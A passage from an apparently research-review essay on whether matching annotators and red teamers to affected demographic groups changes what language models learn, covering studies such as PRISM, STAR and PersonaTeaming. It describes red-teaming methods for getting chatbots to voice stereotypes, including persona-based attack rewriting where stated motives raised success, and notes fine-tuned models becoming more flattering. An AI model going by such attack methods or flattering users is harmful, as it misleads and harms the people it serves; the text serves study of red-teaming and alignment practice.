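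A quota replaces only some of the annotators. Suppose one raises women's share of a developer's annotator pool from 30 to 50 per cent. If the effect grows in proportion to women's share, toxicity falls by 0.007, a fifth of the 0.035 drop from replacing an all-male pool with an all-female one. That is equivalent to about one answer in 140 changing from completely toxic to completely harmless. Similarly, if Black annotators went from 3 to 13 per cent of a pool by replacing White ones, the share of answers that GPT-4o-mini counts as emotionally aware would fall by about half a percentage point.

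The effect may not be proportional, because tuning can exaggerate whichever view has the majority. If so, a quota would change almost nothing in some pools and a great deal in others. The estimate of 0.035 is also imprecise. The reported p-value implies a true figure between about 0.013 and 0.057, so the quota's effect could be between 0.003 and 0.011. An experiment of this size would probably miss an effect that small in a direct test of the quota.

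The effect on a commercial chatbot might be even smaller, for three reasons. Every prompt was about gender, the topic on which men and women have most reason to disagree. All seven models were versions without the usual safety training, so there was plenty of toxicity for the training to remove. And the researchers trained only on contrasts where the survey had already found a gap.

Ali and colleagues also varied how they collected and combined the ratings. Most of these choices had a bigger effect on toxicity than the sex of the raters did:

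| Change in training | Further reduction in toxicity |
|---|---|
| Women's ratings instead of men's | 0.035 |
| Five-point scale instead of a yes-or-no one | 0.044 |
| Average of the ratings instead of a majority vote | 0.071 |
| Every rating kept instead of a majority vote | 0.084 |
| Direct preference optimization instead of GRPO, a reinforcement-learning method | 0.139 |
| Every rating kept instead of only unanimous ones | 0.203 |

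Keeping every rating reduced toxicity by 0.242, taking a majority vote reduced it by 0.158, and using only answers all raters agreed on reduced it by 0.039. The researchers conclude that disagreement carries useful information and that developers lose it when they take a majority vote. But the three methods also left different amounts of training data. Keeping every rating gave the models 5,475 of them, a majority vote left one label for each of the 1,761 answers, and requiring unanimity left roughly 260. A model trained on 260 examples will usually learn less than one trained on 5,475, whatever the examples are.

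The fairest comparison is between majority voting and averaging, because both produce one label per answer. Averaging reduced toxicity by 0.229, almost as much as keeping every rating, so the quantity of data can't explain most of the majority vote's poor result. Averaging may have done better because an average of three ratings is less noisy than any one of them, rather than because it protects minorities. With three raters and a five-point scale, all three will often choose different points. The researchers broke such ties at random, so their majority vote often amounted to picking one person's rating. It did little better than the rule that always picked one person's rating (0.146).

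The yes-or-no scale had a similar disadvantage because the researchers made it by converting the five-point ratings and dropping the neutral ones, which left fewer examples.

### Whose values did the models learn?

Black participants rated the answers as more emotionally aware than White participants did, yet the model trained on Black participants' ratings was less emotionally aware. The same happened with conservatives. In all three comparisons, the model trained on the harsher group's ratings scored better.

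One possible explanation is that lenient ratings change a model less. If a Black participant approves of an answer that a White participant marks down, only the White participant's rating pushes the model away from it. On this account, the model trained by Black participants represents their values quite well, because it kept producing the kinds of answers that they accepted and others disliked. It scores lower only because GPT-4o-mini's scoring is closer to the White participants' standard.

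The groups may also use rating scales differently. Some people tick "agree" more readily than others, and if that habit is more common in one group, that group's model will differ for a reason unrelated to the group's values. Or Black participants may look for something in an emotionally aware answer that GPT-4o-mini doesn't detect. Ali and colleagues cite research suggesting that Black Americans pay closer attention to emotional nuance when they use AI. That could explain why their ratings differ, though one might expect closer attention to make people harder to please.

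Deciding between these explanations would require a blind test in which Black participants compared answers from both models and said which they preferred. The main experiments didn't include such a test for any group. The researchers checked GPT-4o-mini's scores against those of two human experts on 50 answers and found 85 per cent agreement, but this shows only that the scores match the experts' idea of emotional awareness.

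The paper describes training on feedback from liberal, White and female participants as bringing "improvements". A developer that took the scores at face value would stop hiring Black and conservative raters, even though a quota is meant to include such groups.

Lerner, Ash and colleagues (2024), in *Whose Preferences?*, tested whether a model trained on a group's labels fits that group better. Annotators saw pairs of comments that were alike except that each mentioned a different group, such as Catholics in one and women in the other, and said whether it would be unfair for a moderator to delete only one. The researchers trained separate classifiers on the labels of women and men, White and non-White people, younger and older people, and supporters of different parties. They measured how well each classifier predicted every group's labels, on a scale where 50 per cent is no better than guessing.

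The classifier trained on a group's labels was usually not the best at predicting them. The classifier trained on White annotators' labels predicted non-White annotators' labels with 58.4 per cent accuracy, compared with 55.6 for the one trained on non-White annotators' labels. The classifiers trained on men's and women's labels predicted women's labels about equally well (62.7 and 62.0 per cent). Some groups' labels were easier to predict, whoever had supplied the training data. The classifiers differed from each other by more than chance, so the choice of annotators had an effect, but it wasn't the closer match to each group's labels that a quota is meant to produce.

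This evidence has two weaknesses. The White-trained classifier may have done better just because it had more training data, from about 1,590 White annotators compared with 1,010 non-White ones. The researchers also trained and tested these classifiers only on annotators' guesses about what the average American would say, not on their own opinions. Those guesses matched the annotators' own opinions between 73 and 90 per cent of the time, depending on the group, but a Black annotator's guess about the average American is a poor measure of her values.

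The researchers also had all nine group classifiers vote on each pair, so that small groups counted as much as large ones. For eight of the nine groups, the vote was more accurate than a single classifier trained on everyone's labels. Lerner and colleagues suggest that voting reduces the influence of groups that supplied more labels. However, the better-represented group gained more, with accuracy rising by 5.4 points for White annotators and 4.0 for non-White ones. Combining several classifiers usually improves accuracy whatever they were trained on, which may explain most of the gain.

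### Who chooses the model and who has to use it

Choosing among finished models is a simpler way to test whether it matters who judges them, because it removes training as a source of error. PRISM, the dataset that several of the earlier studies used, makes this possible. *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024) describes how 1,500 people born in 75 countries held 8,011 conversations with 21 language models. The participants wrote their own prompts and rated the answers on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect". The researchers recruited 300 people in the United States and 300 in Britain to match each country's census on age, sex and ethnicity.

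When people write their own prompts, the make-up of the pool can affect the topics as well as the ratings. Women and non-binary people brought up gender and LGBTQ+ issues more than men did. Older people asked more about elections and travel, and Americans asked about abortion more than people in any other region. These tendencies were modest. About 11 per cent of the tested links between identity and topic were significant, and most clusters of very similar prompts were as demographically mixed as a random draw would be. For example, seven religious and seven non-religious people wrote the prompts in a cluster about whether God exists.

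The groups also ranked the models differently. One model ranked seven places lower among participants in Asia than it did overall, and another ranked seven places higher among those in Africa. But when Kirk and colleagues repeatedly drew random samples of 100 people, the order of the top ten models changed a good deal between samples. Some of the regional differences may therefore be due to chance, and a developer that asks only a hundred people which model is best will get an unreliable answer, even if the sample meets its demographic quotas perfectly.

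In the case study closest to a quota, the researchers let a small group pick its favourite model, then calculated how satisfied other people would be if they all had to use it. They repeated this many times with random groups of 10, 20, 50 and 100 people from each national sample, and with groups of 100 men, 100 white people and 100 people aged 45 or over.

Small groups more often picked a model that suited the population badly. For Americans as a whole, groups of 100 men did worse than representative groups of the same size. The representative groups were at least as likely to pick a model that reached any given level of average satisfaction. Groups of 100 white people did slightly better than representative groups by the same test, but non-white Americans were worse off when only white people chose.

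The last result shows why average satisfaction is a poor test of a quota. White people are a majority of the sample, so 100 of them estimate the majority's favourite more precisely than a mixed group can. That raises the average, but leaves the people who had no part in the choice worse off. Choosing a single model also limits what any group could achieve. American participants ranked the most popular model first at most 45 per cent of the time, even though they saw only four models at once.

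The study didn't train any models, so it can't show whether a quota would change what a model learns. A panel choosing one of 21 models can have a large effect if two models are close and its vote decides between them, whereas fine-tuning makes many small adjustments.

### Training on a panel that meets a quota

Sana and colleagues drew their quota panel of 145 people from PRISM and tested it in training. They fine-tuned Llama models of three sizes, from one to eight billion parameters, in four ways:

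- on the ratings of the 145 panel members only (the "hard panel")
- on everyone's ratings, weighted by each person's chance of being drawn for such a panel (the "soft panel")
- on everyone's ratings without weights
- on PRISM's own representative American sample

They then compared the models with the 75-clause constitution that a separate, representative panel of Americans had written. The hard panel ranked first under all six methods the researchers used to combine the results. The hard panel and the American sample both beat the soft panel, which beat the unweighted data. The differences were larger in the larger models. This is the most direct evidence that a demographic quota can bring a model closer to a population's values, and the measure of those values came from outside the training data.

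It isn't clear how much of the improvement came from demographics. The researchers prove that the soft panel's training objective equals the hard panel's objective averaged over all the panels the lottery could have drawn. Both have the same target demographic mix, and the soft panel has more data, so it should do at least as well if only the mix matters. The hard panel's lead must therefore have another cause, such as luck in the draw, since the researchers drew and trained on only one panel, or the effect of a smaller dataset on training.

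The lottery also drew on participants from all over the world, so the panel matched the demographic profile of the United States in age, religion and so on, but its members came from several countries. Its lead over the actual American sample could mean that attributes such as religion and education matter more than nationality, or it could again be due to chance.

The soft panel's lead over the unweighted data is better evidence for demographic weighting, because both used the same people's comparisons. But besides bringing the demographic mix closer to America's, the weighting stopped people who had made many comparisons from counting for more than the rest. To isolate the quota's effect, one would train on many panels of 145, some drawn to fit the quota and others at random, and compare the two groups' average results.

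### Reweighting the labels instead of recruiting

The soft panel is an example of a cheaper alternative to a quota, in which the developer keeps its existing annotators and counts some more heavily. Survey researchers have long done this when too few people from some group answer a poll. *Aligning NLP Models with Target Population Perspectives using PAIR* (Eckman, Ma and colleagues, 2025) applies the method to annotation. Each annotator gets a weight equal to their group's share of the population divided by its share of the pool. If 10 per cent of the population is deaf but only 2 per cent of the pool is, each deaf annotator gets a weight of 5 and each hearing annotator a weight of about 0.92. PAIR then scales the weights, rounds them to whole numbers and copies each person's labels that many times.

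The researchers tested it on 3,000 tweets that real people had labelled for offensive language and hate speech, but they invented the annotator groups. Half of the invented annotators were stricter than the original ones and half were more lenient by the same margin, which the researchers varied from 5 to 30 percentage points. A representative dataset had six strict and six lenient labels per tweet. An unrepresentative one had six lenient labels and only three strict ones, and PAIR corrected the imbalance by using each strict label twice.

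PAIR worked for offensive language. The researchers compared the probability that a classifier gave each tweet with the share of annotators who had called it offensive. Classifiers trained on unrepresentative labels had larger errors, especially when the two types of annotator differed more. After PAIR, the error was about the same as with representative labels. But the make-up of the pool made hardly any difference when the researchers scored the classifiers' yes-or-no verdicts. For example, adding strict annotators might raise a tweet's probability from 60 to 70 per cent, but the verdict would be "offensive" either way.

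For hate speech, PAIR improved neither the probabilities nor the verdicts, and over part of the range the unrepresentative labels gave more accurate probabilities than the representative ones. The researchers suspect that hate speech, at about 17 per cent of the labels, was too rare for the missing annotators to have much effect. When they repeated the test on tweets where 40 to 60 per cent of the original annotators had agreed with the label, representative and repaired data both gave better results than unrepresentative data for hate speech and offensive language. This fits the idea that the choice of annotators matters most on contested items.

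In Eckman and colleagues' simulation, only a person's type affected how strict they were. In reality, a developer has to guess which characteristics matter, and weighting by the wrong ones does nothing. The developer may need to consider several characteristics together, since *Modeling Human Perspectives with Socio-Demographic Representations* (2026) reports that combinations of traits helped to explain labels. Copying labels also adds no new people. If two deaf annotators stand in for ten and one of them has unusual views, those views count five times. A recruitment quota costs more, but it brings in eight other deaf people who may disagree with her.

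### Do people prefer a model trained on diverse feedback?

Most of these experiments leave the final judgement to a formula or another model. Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *PRISM-X*, instead went back to the people who had supplied the feedback. Two years after the original study, 530 PRISM participants from 52 countries returned and talked to four models side by side, without knowing which was which:

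- Llama 3.1, a general-purpose model, as its developer released it
- the same model fine-tuned on everyone's PRISM ratings pooled together
- a version that was also tuned to each individual, by learning a short code for that person from their own ratings
- a Llama model with a written description of the participant in its instructions

Both fine-tuned models did better than the original. After one answer from each model, participants preferred the individually tuned model 32 per cent of the time, the pooled one 28 per cent, the original 22 per cent and the one with the written description 18 per cent. After longer conversations, they rated the individually tuned model 5.8 points higher than the original on a 100-point scale and the pooled model 4.3 points higher, so individual tuning added about 1.5 points over pooled tuning. In hypothetical bids, participants valued the individually tuned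 model at ten cents a week more than the pooled one.

The experiment compared the model trained on PRISM feedback with the original model, which had no PRISM data, so the result shows the benefit of additional feedback from these participants. It doesn't show that the pool's diversity made people prefer the model, because there was no less diverse pool for comparison. Feedback from 1,500 young American men might have had the same benefit. A fair test would train another model on an equal amount of data from a narrow pool and have the same 530 people compare it with the PRISM-trained model.

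Some of the benefit also came from longer answers. The fine-tuned models' first answers averaged about 355 characters, compared with 306 for the original's, and every extra 100 characters raised the odds that a participant would choose an answer by 57 per cent. At that rate, the additional 49 characters would raise the odds by about 25 per cent. The pooled model's odds were 31 per cent higher than the original's, so length could account for most of its lead on the first answer. The individually tuned model still had a clear advantage after the researchers adjusted for length.

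Fine-tuning also made the models more flattering and more likely to act like a friend. Participants rewarded both traits, although Kirk and colleagues worry that they may be bad for people in the long run. If annotators from every group like long, specific and flattering answers, the model will learn these shared preferences whoever the annotators are, and they may outweigh the differences between groups.

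Shared tastes could also explain why individual tuning added so little. The researchers thought that pooling ratings from people who want contradictory things might make the model worse for each of them, but they found no sign of this. But there are other explanations. The average participant had supplied only about 46 ratings, which may be too few to learn how that person's preferences differ from other people's. The pooled model could also have picked up some differences from the prompts. For example, people who ask about God may tend to like a certain kind of answer. And an average over all conversations can't show whether individual tuning helped a lot on the few subjects where people's values conflict.

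Participants gave an average of 65 points to a model tuned on their own ratings and 52 to one whose instructions mentioned demographic characteristics such as their age, sex and employment. The models given written descriptions of participants also wrote the shortest answers, which accounts for much of their lower score.

The researchers then had GPT-4o play each participant, based on that person's demographics and stated values. Given transcripts of the real conversations, GPT-4o ranked the four models in nearly the same order overall as the participants did. But it picked the individual participant's favourite only 40 per cent of the time, compared with 25 per cent by chance. Participants' own ratings and rankings agreed on a favourite 69 per cent of the time. A developer may therefore be able to use an AI judge to predict which model most people will like, but not whether a deaf user would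 prefer the model that deaf annotators trained.

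## Whether red teamers from the affected group find different harms

People from a group can influence a model before anyone retrains it, by finding failures that other people miss. Weidinger and colleagues tested this in STAR, Google DeepMind's red-teaming project. In January 2024, 225 red teamers held 8,360 conversations with one of the company's models, averaging 16 turns each, and 286 annotators judged whether the model had broken the assigned safety rule. Most people did both jobs, so there were 313 participants in total, all living in the United States.

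For two of the rules, against hate speech and against discriminatory stereotypes, the instructions also named a group to target by race, gender or both. Members of that group made half of these attacks and most of the judgements, and people outside it made the rest. STAR therefore tested separately whether group membership mattered for attacking and for judging, and the two tests had different results.

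### Members as judges

The table gives the share of judgements in which annotators said the model had definitely or probably broken the rule.

| Rule | In-group annotators | Out-group annotators | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hate speech | 50% | 41% | below 0.01 |
| Stereotypes | 44% | 41% | 0.37 |
| Both together | 45% | 39% | 0.01 |

The paper's text gives the last out-group figure as 30 per cent, but its main table has 39 and a table in the appendix has 38, so the 30 is probably a mistake. The 39 is also odd because it is lower than the figure for either rule alone, which can't happen if all three rows cover the same conversations. The overall gap may be closer to four points than six.

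In-group annotators were clearly more likely than out-group annotators to report hate speech, and would report about 90 more violations in 1,000 conversations testing that rule. The study found no significant gap for stereotypes, but judging by the p-value, the true gap could be as large as about ten percentage points, so matching annotators to the affected group could still matter there.

Two problems make even the hate-speech result less certain. First, the comparison pools all the conversations, but only 17 per cent had both in-group and out-group annotators, so the two groups mostly judged different conversations. Second, the significance tests treated every judgement as independent, although each annotator made many. Maurer and colleagues corrected the same flaw in the POPQUORN analysis. It probably matters less in STAR, because the same person can be in-group for one conversation and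 out-group for the next.

Weidinger and colleagues also read a random sample of the annotators' written reasons. In-group annotators more often objected when the model alluded to the group without naming it, or repeated a "positive" stereotype. Out-group annotators more often objected when the user said something prejudiced and the model did not challenge it. They were also more likely to judge a conversation acceptable because the model had refused or added a disclaimer. These are impressions from reading, not counts, but they suggest that each set of annotators noticed some harms the other tended to overlook. If so, a developer who used only in-group annotators would gain some findings but lose others.

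Some disagreements were about the wording of the rule, such as whether a story that describes violence against slaves "promotes" violence, or whether a generalisation about Hispanic people breaks the rule if statistics support it. The annotators were applying the company's policy, unlike participants in the public-input exercises that some developers run. In Coyne's terms this is extension, and in-group annotators may have been better at spotting violations of a rule they hadn't set.

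Reporting more violations doesn't prove that they were right. Weidinger and colleagues argue that members of a group know the insults directed at it better than outsiders do and have a stronger claim to decide what offends them. In ordinary labelling, however, *ModelCitizens* (2025) reports that outsiders miss some harms and see others in material that members consider benign. *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)* (2026) argues that comparing members with outsiders hides disagreement among the members.

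### Members as attackers

In-group red teamers made the model break the assigned rule in 26 per cent of attempts, compared with 29 per cent for out-group red teamers. The difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.30). The data are compatible with in-group red teamers being anywhere from about nine percentage points less successful to three points more successful, so they are unlikely to have a large advantage.

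But success rates don't show whether members of the affected group find different harms, because two teams could succeed equally often and find different failures. Weidinger and colleagues expected members to know the stereotypes that real bigots use, and so to write more realistic attacks. Testing that would require comparing what the successful conversations contained.

One result hints that in-group red teamers find different harms. When the researchers counted violations of any rule, in-group red teamers succeeded in 41 per cent of attempts and out-group ones in 35 per cent (p = 0.10). Subtracting violations of the assigned rule leaves 15 per cent of in-group attempts that broke only some other rule, compared with 6 per cent of out-group attempts. Members may have found harms that nobody had asked them to look for, as Carol Moseley-Braun did in the US Senate. However, the researchers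 didn't test the difference between 15 and 6 per cent. The annotators judged only the assigned rule, so the reports of other violations presumably came from the red teamers, and members may simply have reported more.

The instructions also left red teamers little room to use their experience. They fixed the rule, the target, the purpose of the conversation and how aggressive to be, so red teamers could choose only the topic. About 25 per cent of a sample of STAR conversations fell into a cluster about bias, mainly against women, compared with 4 per cent in an earlier Anthropic dataset and 1 per cent in one from a public contest at the DEF CON hacking conference. Those projects used different people and models, but the difference is large enough that the instructions probably explain most of it. A developer can get more attacks concerning a neglected group by asking for them, whoever the red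 teamers are.

Weidinger and colleagues found evidence that matching annotators to the affected group changes the list of failures a developer receives. They didn't retrain the model on those failures, and any change in its behavior would depend on what the developer does with the list.

### What experience adds

STAR's red teamers worked from detailed instructions, while participants in a South Korean study had more freedom to draw on their own lives. For *Dark and Bright Side of Participatory Red-Teaming with Targets of Stereotyping* (2026), Kim, Lim and colleagues recruited 20 students and graduates of universities outside Seoul. Many Koreans regard such people as less able, and this prejudice affects hiring and marriage. Each participant spent 45 minutes trying to make a commercial chatbot, usually ChatGPT, express the prejudice.

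Participants drew on their own experiences or those of people they knew. One had worked as a private tutor and had heard that parents in a certain area wanted tutors from prestigious universities, so he built a scenario around such a parent. Others noticed when an answer gave them the same unease they had felt in real encounters, and asked more about it.

They also objected to things an outsider might accept. They marked an unstated assumption that regional universities are inferior in 35 places, more often than any other harm. They disliked answers that treated discrimination as a fact of life and advised people to overcome it by their own efforts. STAR's in-group annotators similarly paid attention to indirect references. But the Korean participants also blamed the chatbot for failing to rebut a prejudiced remark, which in STAR was more typical of the out-group. The harms that one group's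 members notice may therefore be a poor predictor of those another group's members will notice.

The participants judged 52 of their 82 attempts successful. The study had no comparison group of outsiders, so it doesn't show whether graduates of Seoul universities would have done worse or found different harms. The evidence that the participants' experience helped comes mostly from their own accounts of how they worked, though these are specific enough to be believable.

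Even these participants didn't always record their own reactions. When an answer backed up a stereotype with statistics, many made themselves rate it as safe although it upset them, because they thought a professional judgement should be objective. A developer who recruits people for their experience can lose the benefit of it by letting them think their feelings don't count as evidence.

### What it costs the people who do it

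Kim and colleagues gave participants psychological questionnaires before and after the task. Distress and negative feelings both rose by an average of about one standard deviation of the individual changes, which researchers usually call a large effect. Participants also became more conscious of stigma (0.71 standard deviations) and thought less highly of their group and their place in it (0.47). Their individual self-esteem and positive feelings didn't change significantly.

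Five of the 20 participants had reactions worrying enough for the researchers to recommend follow-up support. These included a pounding heart, shame and passive acceptance of what the chatbot had written. Because the chatbot had learned from so many people's writing, several participants took its insults as evidence of what other Koreans privately think. One said it felt as though "the whole world is speaking to me". Another participant never got the chatbot to express the prejudice and was ashamed of having tried so hard to make it call people like him inferior, although others found its refusals comforting.

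The work also had benefits. Fourteen participants said that 45 minutes was too short. Many became more critical of chatbot responses and felt proud of using a painful experience to protect others. Kim and colleagues suggest that this sense of purpose may explain why individual self-esteem did not fall.

The study had no control group, so it's unclear how much of the effect came from being the target and how much came from spending 45 minutes provoking insults. The researchers also measured feelings only immediately afterwards. Still, they took more care than a company might. They excluded seven applicants who showed signs of trauma, had researchers trained in counselling psychology watch for distress, and paid people in full if they stopped early. The sessions were also short, whereas STAR's participants averaged about ten hours of work each, with rest breaks and the right to opt out. If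 the harm accumulates, regular red teamers could be worse off than the Korean participants.

*When Testing AI Tests Us* (2025) argues that red teamers' unmet mental-health needs are a workplace safety issue, and looks for protections in other jobs that involve playing a role or seeing violence, such as acting and conflict photography. Kim and colleagues suggest also counting a chatbot's good answers as successes, so that participants don't succeed only when it insults them. In STAR, matching made a clear difference to judging but not to attacking, so a developer could also protect members of the group by recruiting them as annotators and having other people provoke the model, though the annotators would still have to read the insults.

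### What organisations do with the findings

A red teamer can find a new harm and still have no effect on the model. For *Organization Matters*, Ren, Cheon and Li (2025) interviewed 17 people in China who did red teaming or worked closely with it. Eleven said testing began only after developers had built the system. By then, fixing a basic flaw could delay the release, so managers had reason not to want one found. One red teamer said his boss had hinted on the fifth day of a test that the team should let the defenders win. Another said managers were furious when his team exposed a weakness that nobody knew how to repair, and ordered the team to stop.

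Others looked only for what a regulator might punish. One red teamer checked whether a government chatbot would repeat any of the four to five thousand sensitive terms on a list. An engineer at an online retailer said her company aimed to be the second-least compliant in the industry, because regulators would go after the least compliant. In workplaces like these, a red teamer from an affected group who reported a harm that regulators wouldn't punish would probably change nothing.

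When asked whom their testing was meant to protect, red teamers gave vague and inconsistent answers, and few had used any research on real users. *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* (Alvarado Garcia, Wan and colleagues, 2026) found something similar in interviews with 22 practitioners who build or use collections of test prompts. The way they thought about risk led them to neglect who would use a model and in what circumstances.

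The red teamers had little power to insist on changes. In one government project, six junior red teamers faced seventeen senior engineers on the defending side. In another, the whole red team was four part-time interns. Most companies offered no formal psychological support, so colleagues supported each other or kept quiet.

Only two of the 17 interviewees were women. One of them said her company had gradually given women all the work of testing for AI-generated pornography. Some men had found it distressing and left or moved to other tasks, and managers considered women less likely to quit. Women were therefore well represented on a subject where they might well notice harms that men miss, but the managers had chosen them for their endurance rather than their judgement.

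Ren and colleagues recruited their interviewees through social networks and personal referrals, and more than half had less than a year of red-teaming experience, so the interviews can't show how common these practices are, in China or elsewhere. They do show several ways the fourth condition for a quota, that a decision survives later steps, can fail in practice.

### Artificial members of the group

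Given the distress and the expense, a developer might prefer to have a language model play the members of a group. Gajewska, Derbent and colleagues (2025), in *Algorithmic Fairness in NLP*, tried this for judging by having two models assess 1,200 statements about six groups, either as a member of the group or as an outsider. For example, a model judged statements about Muslims once as a Muslim and once as a Catholic. When the instructions named only an identity, the in-group persona identified hate speech more accurately for all six groups.

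This appears similar to STAR's result, without the burden on people, but the researchers measured accuracy against labels from crowd workers who were not matched to the groups, so a persona scored well by agreeing with a general pool. The in-group personas also flagged more statements, but this may only reflect the exaggerated stereotype of who takes offence that Occhipinti and colleagues found in models told to answer as women.

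*PersonaTeaming* (Deng, Jha and colleagues, 2026) added personas to a program that automatically rewrites harmful requests as attacks, and tested it on six models. Without personas, 15.3 per cent of the attacks succeeded. With two everyday characters, a stay-at-home mother and a yoga instructor, the rates were 14.3 and 13.3 per cent. With two characters who had a political agenda, they were about 21 and 26 per cent. When the program invented a suitable everyday character for each request, the rate was 16 per cent, and the prompts had the most varied wording of any version.

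Deng and colleagues conclude that demographic details mainly add variety, while a stated motive makes attacks succeed. They tested only two fixed characters of each type, and these also differed in expertise, so the conclusion is more a reasonable guess than a finding. Their measure of variety counts repeated words, so it can rise without the program finding a new kind of harm. An AI model decided which attacks had succeeded, and no member of any group checked its decisions.

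The researchers then had 11 industry practitioners write their own personas. One said most of the resulting prompts sounded like outsiders describing a group, not like its members. Deng and colleagues accept that personas can be stereotypical and don't replace experience. For high-stakes subjects, they recommend that someone from the community review the persona or help write it.

The practitioners' behaviour may also help explain why STAR's in-group red teamers did no better than outsiders. Ten of the 11 wrote a persona based on themselves, and people were more reluctant to escalate when writing in the first person. "Writing 'I' felt too close and I kept pulling back," one said. Some of the Korean participants were similarly hesitant. Members of a group may know better which lines of attack to try but be less willing to pursue them, and the two effects could cancel out in a success rate.

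### Expanding what people have written

Another approach uses language models to write variations on prompts by real people. Quaye, Parrish and colleagues (2026) report in *Bridging the Scale Gap* that this increased the geographic and demographic coverage of three sets of test prompts for image generators about twentyfold, and that the variations were about as effective as the original prompts.

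*From Seed to Harvest* (Quaye, Rastogi and colleagues, 2025), an earlier paper on the same method, expanded 1,000 human prompts into 27,650, and the number of places named rose from 58 to 535. Part of that increase comes from having about 28 times as many prompts. A simpler version also produced 1,000 prompts, which makes it a fairer comparison, and these named 186 places, about three times as many as the human set. So language models do seem to broaden coverage, but by less than the ninefold increase in the larger set.

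Three automatic classifiers checked the resulting images for harm. Two of them mainly detect nudity and sexual content. The share of images flagged by one rose from 15 to 36 per cent, while the share flagged by the other fell from 41 to 31 per cent. The third covers violence, hate and bias, the harms for which a group's own judgement matters most, and the share it flagged fell from 18 to 12 per cent. Either the new prompts produced such images less often or the classifier failed to recognise the harm in them. The researchers' own example shows how easily a classifier could miss it. A request for a picture of "Friday prayers" produced only Muslims, although other faiths also hold services on Fridays. Such an image contains nothing violent or obscene, and only someone who knows about those other services would see what is missing.

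Quaye and colleagues acknowledge that the method depends on the variety of the original prompts and may repeat their biases. If no deaf person wrote any of them, the variations could mention deaf people many times and still miss what deaf people object to. The method also produces far more images than members of a group could judge. The 27,650 prompts produced over 138,000 images, and having two people spend one minute each on every image would take about 4,600 hours, nearly three times what STAR spent on annotation. A developer would have to choose a sample for human judges, and using the classifiers to choose it would tend to leave out the harms that only those judges could recognise.

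## Who AI developers recruit and how much they let them decide

In most of the training experiments, annotators gave their own opinions. In commercial annotation, a client typically writes the rules, a contractor hires people to apply them, and supervisors check the results. A demographic quota for hiring annotators then does not change who decides what a correct label is.

OpenAI described one such pool in its 2022 paper on InstructGPT. The company hired about 40 contractors through Upwork, a freelancing website, and Scale AI, an annotation company. Most were English speakers in the United States or Southeast Asia, and the researchers acknowledged that the contractors didn't represent everyone the model would affect. The researchers wanted people who could recognise offensive language about many groups, but wrote that they couldn't legally hire contractors by demographic criteria. Instead,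 they asked applicants which topics and cultural groups they felt able to judge, so a hearing applicant could have said that she knew what offends deaf people.

Annotation has since become an office job as well as a freelance one. *Whose AI Dream?* (2022) describes annotators in India, many of them with engineering degrees. According to a summary by the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, some had hoped to become machine-learning engineers, and private firms increasingly employ such annotators full time. Such a firm could meet a quota for women by hiring only women who had studied engineering.

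As chatbots have improved, untrained people have found it harder to spot their mistakes, so developers have turned to specialists for subjects such as medicine, which further narrows the pool of potential annotators. One dataset curator interviewed for *A Taxonomy of Challenges to Curating Fair Datasets* (2024) struggled to find medical experts to label X-rays and other scans even at $75 or $100 an hour. A developer who can barely recruit enough doctors is unlikely to turn any away to balance their ages. Useful expertise doesn't always require a degree. In a review of annotation research, Munir, Mah and colleagues (2026) cite a study of tweets by vulnerable people in Chicago, in which student annotators' labels diverged from those of people who knew the community.

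### What screening and guidelines do to a quota

An answer key is a set of test questions for which the developer has already decided the right answers. Suppose a developer gives applicants 20 such questions and requires 15 correct answers. Five of the questions are about disability, and on these the developer considers early implant surgery the better advice. As in an earlier example, 70 per cent of deaf people and 40 per cent of hearing people prefer an answer that gives sign language equal space. Applicants who share the developer's view match the key 90 per cent of the time. The others also match it 90 per cent of the time on the 15 general questions, but only 10 per cent of the time on the five about disability.

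About 99 per cent of the applicants who share the developer's view will pass, compared with 37 per cent of those who don't. Among those who pass, only 47 per cent of the deaf people and 20 per cent of the hearing people prefer the answer with sign language. The gap between the two groups has hardly shrunk, from 30 points to 27. But both groups are now more likely to share the developer's view, and most of the deaf annotators hold a view that only a minority of deaf people hold.

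Guidelines that specify the answer remove much more of the difference. If they tell annotators to prefer early surgery, and annotators comply nine times in ten and otherwise follow their own opinion, the 27-point gap falls to less than three points. The developer could then fill half the pool with deaf people and get almost the same labels.

In practice, guidelines rarely settle everything. In STAR, all annotators applied the same written rule, yet those from the targeted group reported hate speech more often than others did. InstructGPT's annotators had passed a screening test and still agreed only about 73 per cent of the time. OpenAI also used the same suppliers to recruit a second group of annotators, who had not taken the test or produced any of the training data. They preferred InstructGPT's answers to the older model's about as often as the screened annotators did. This suggests that,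 for everyday requests, screening may not have excluded many people with distinctive preferences. But there were too few annotators to show how screening affected the representation of a small group's views.

### Why diversity ranks low in practice

In *A hunt for the Snark*, Kapania, Taylor and Wang surveyed 44 people who build machine-learning systems and interviewed 16. Most survey respondents recognised that annotators' backgrounds affect the quality of a dataset, but few considered those backgrounds when recruiting. They usually chose annotators by language or location and rarely by experience.

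According to Wang's (2023) summary of the study, many practitioners justified this by saying that their tasks had definite answers and that training could teach anyone to be objective. They divided the work into small, repeatable steps and treated disagreement as a sign of unclear instructions or a poorly informed annotator. Even those who did recruit a variety of people often hoped that combining their perspectives would produce a neutral model. On that view, a deaf annotator is there to offset other people's bias, and her own judgement is also treated as a bias to offset.

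Practitioners also faced practical obstacles. Many hired through outside platforms and didn't know who was labelling their data. Privacy law and company policy restricted what they could ask annotators. One of the dataset curators in *A Taxonomy of Challenges to Curating Fair Datasets* wanted annotators with varied backgrounds and beliefs but said that asking about them might be illegal in some countries. Some projects had so little time that practitioners resolved inconsistent labels themselves instead of going back to the annotators, who might be several time zones away. Teams were also under pressure to get a working product out before working on diversity.

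The practitioners may have been right about their own tasks. Some worked on translation, or on converting sentences into a form a computer can process, where whether an annotator is deaf or religious may seldom matter. The study also predates the rush to build chatbots, whose developers have more reason to think about values. But a developer who wanted a quota and bought its labels from a contractor would still face the same obstacles.

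Milagros Miceli, Martin Schuessler and Tianling Yang did fieldwork for *Between Subjectivity and Imposition* (2020) at two companies, in Argentina and Bulgaria, whose employees labelled images for clients. Managers passed the clients' categories to the annotators, who mostly took them for granted. The researchers concluded that the labels reflected the priorities of people higher up far more than the annotators' personal views. In later work with Julian Posada, Miceli and Yang argued that researchers who look for bias in annotators overlook the power of whoever commissions the data.

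If that is right, a quota adds members of a group where they have the least say. An annotator who thinks a category is insulting can complain, but her employer wants to keep the client and she wants to keep her job. The argument applies less to projects such as PRISM, where researchers asked people for their own preferences and didn't judge their responses against a correct answer.

### The case for tight guidelines

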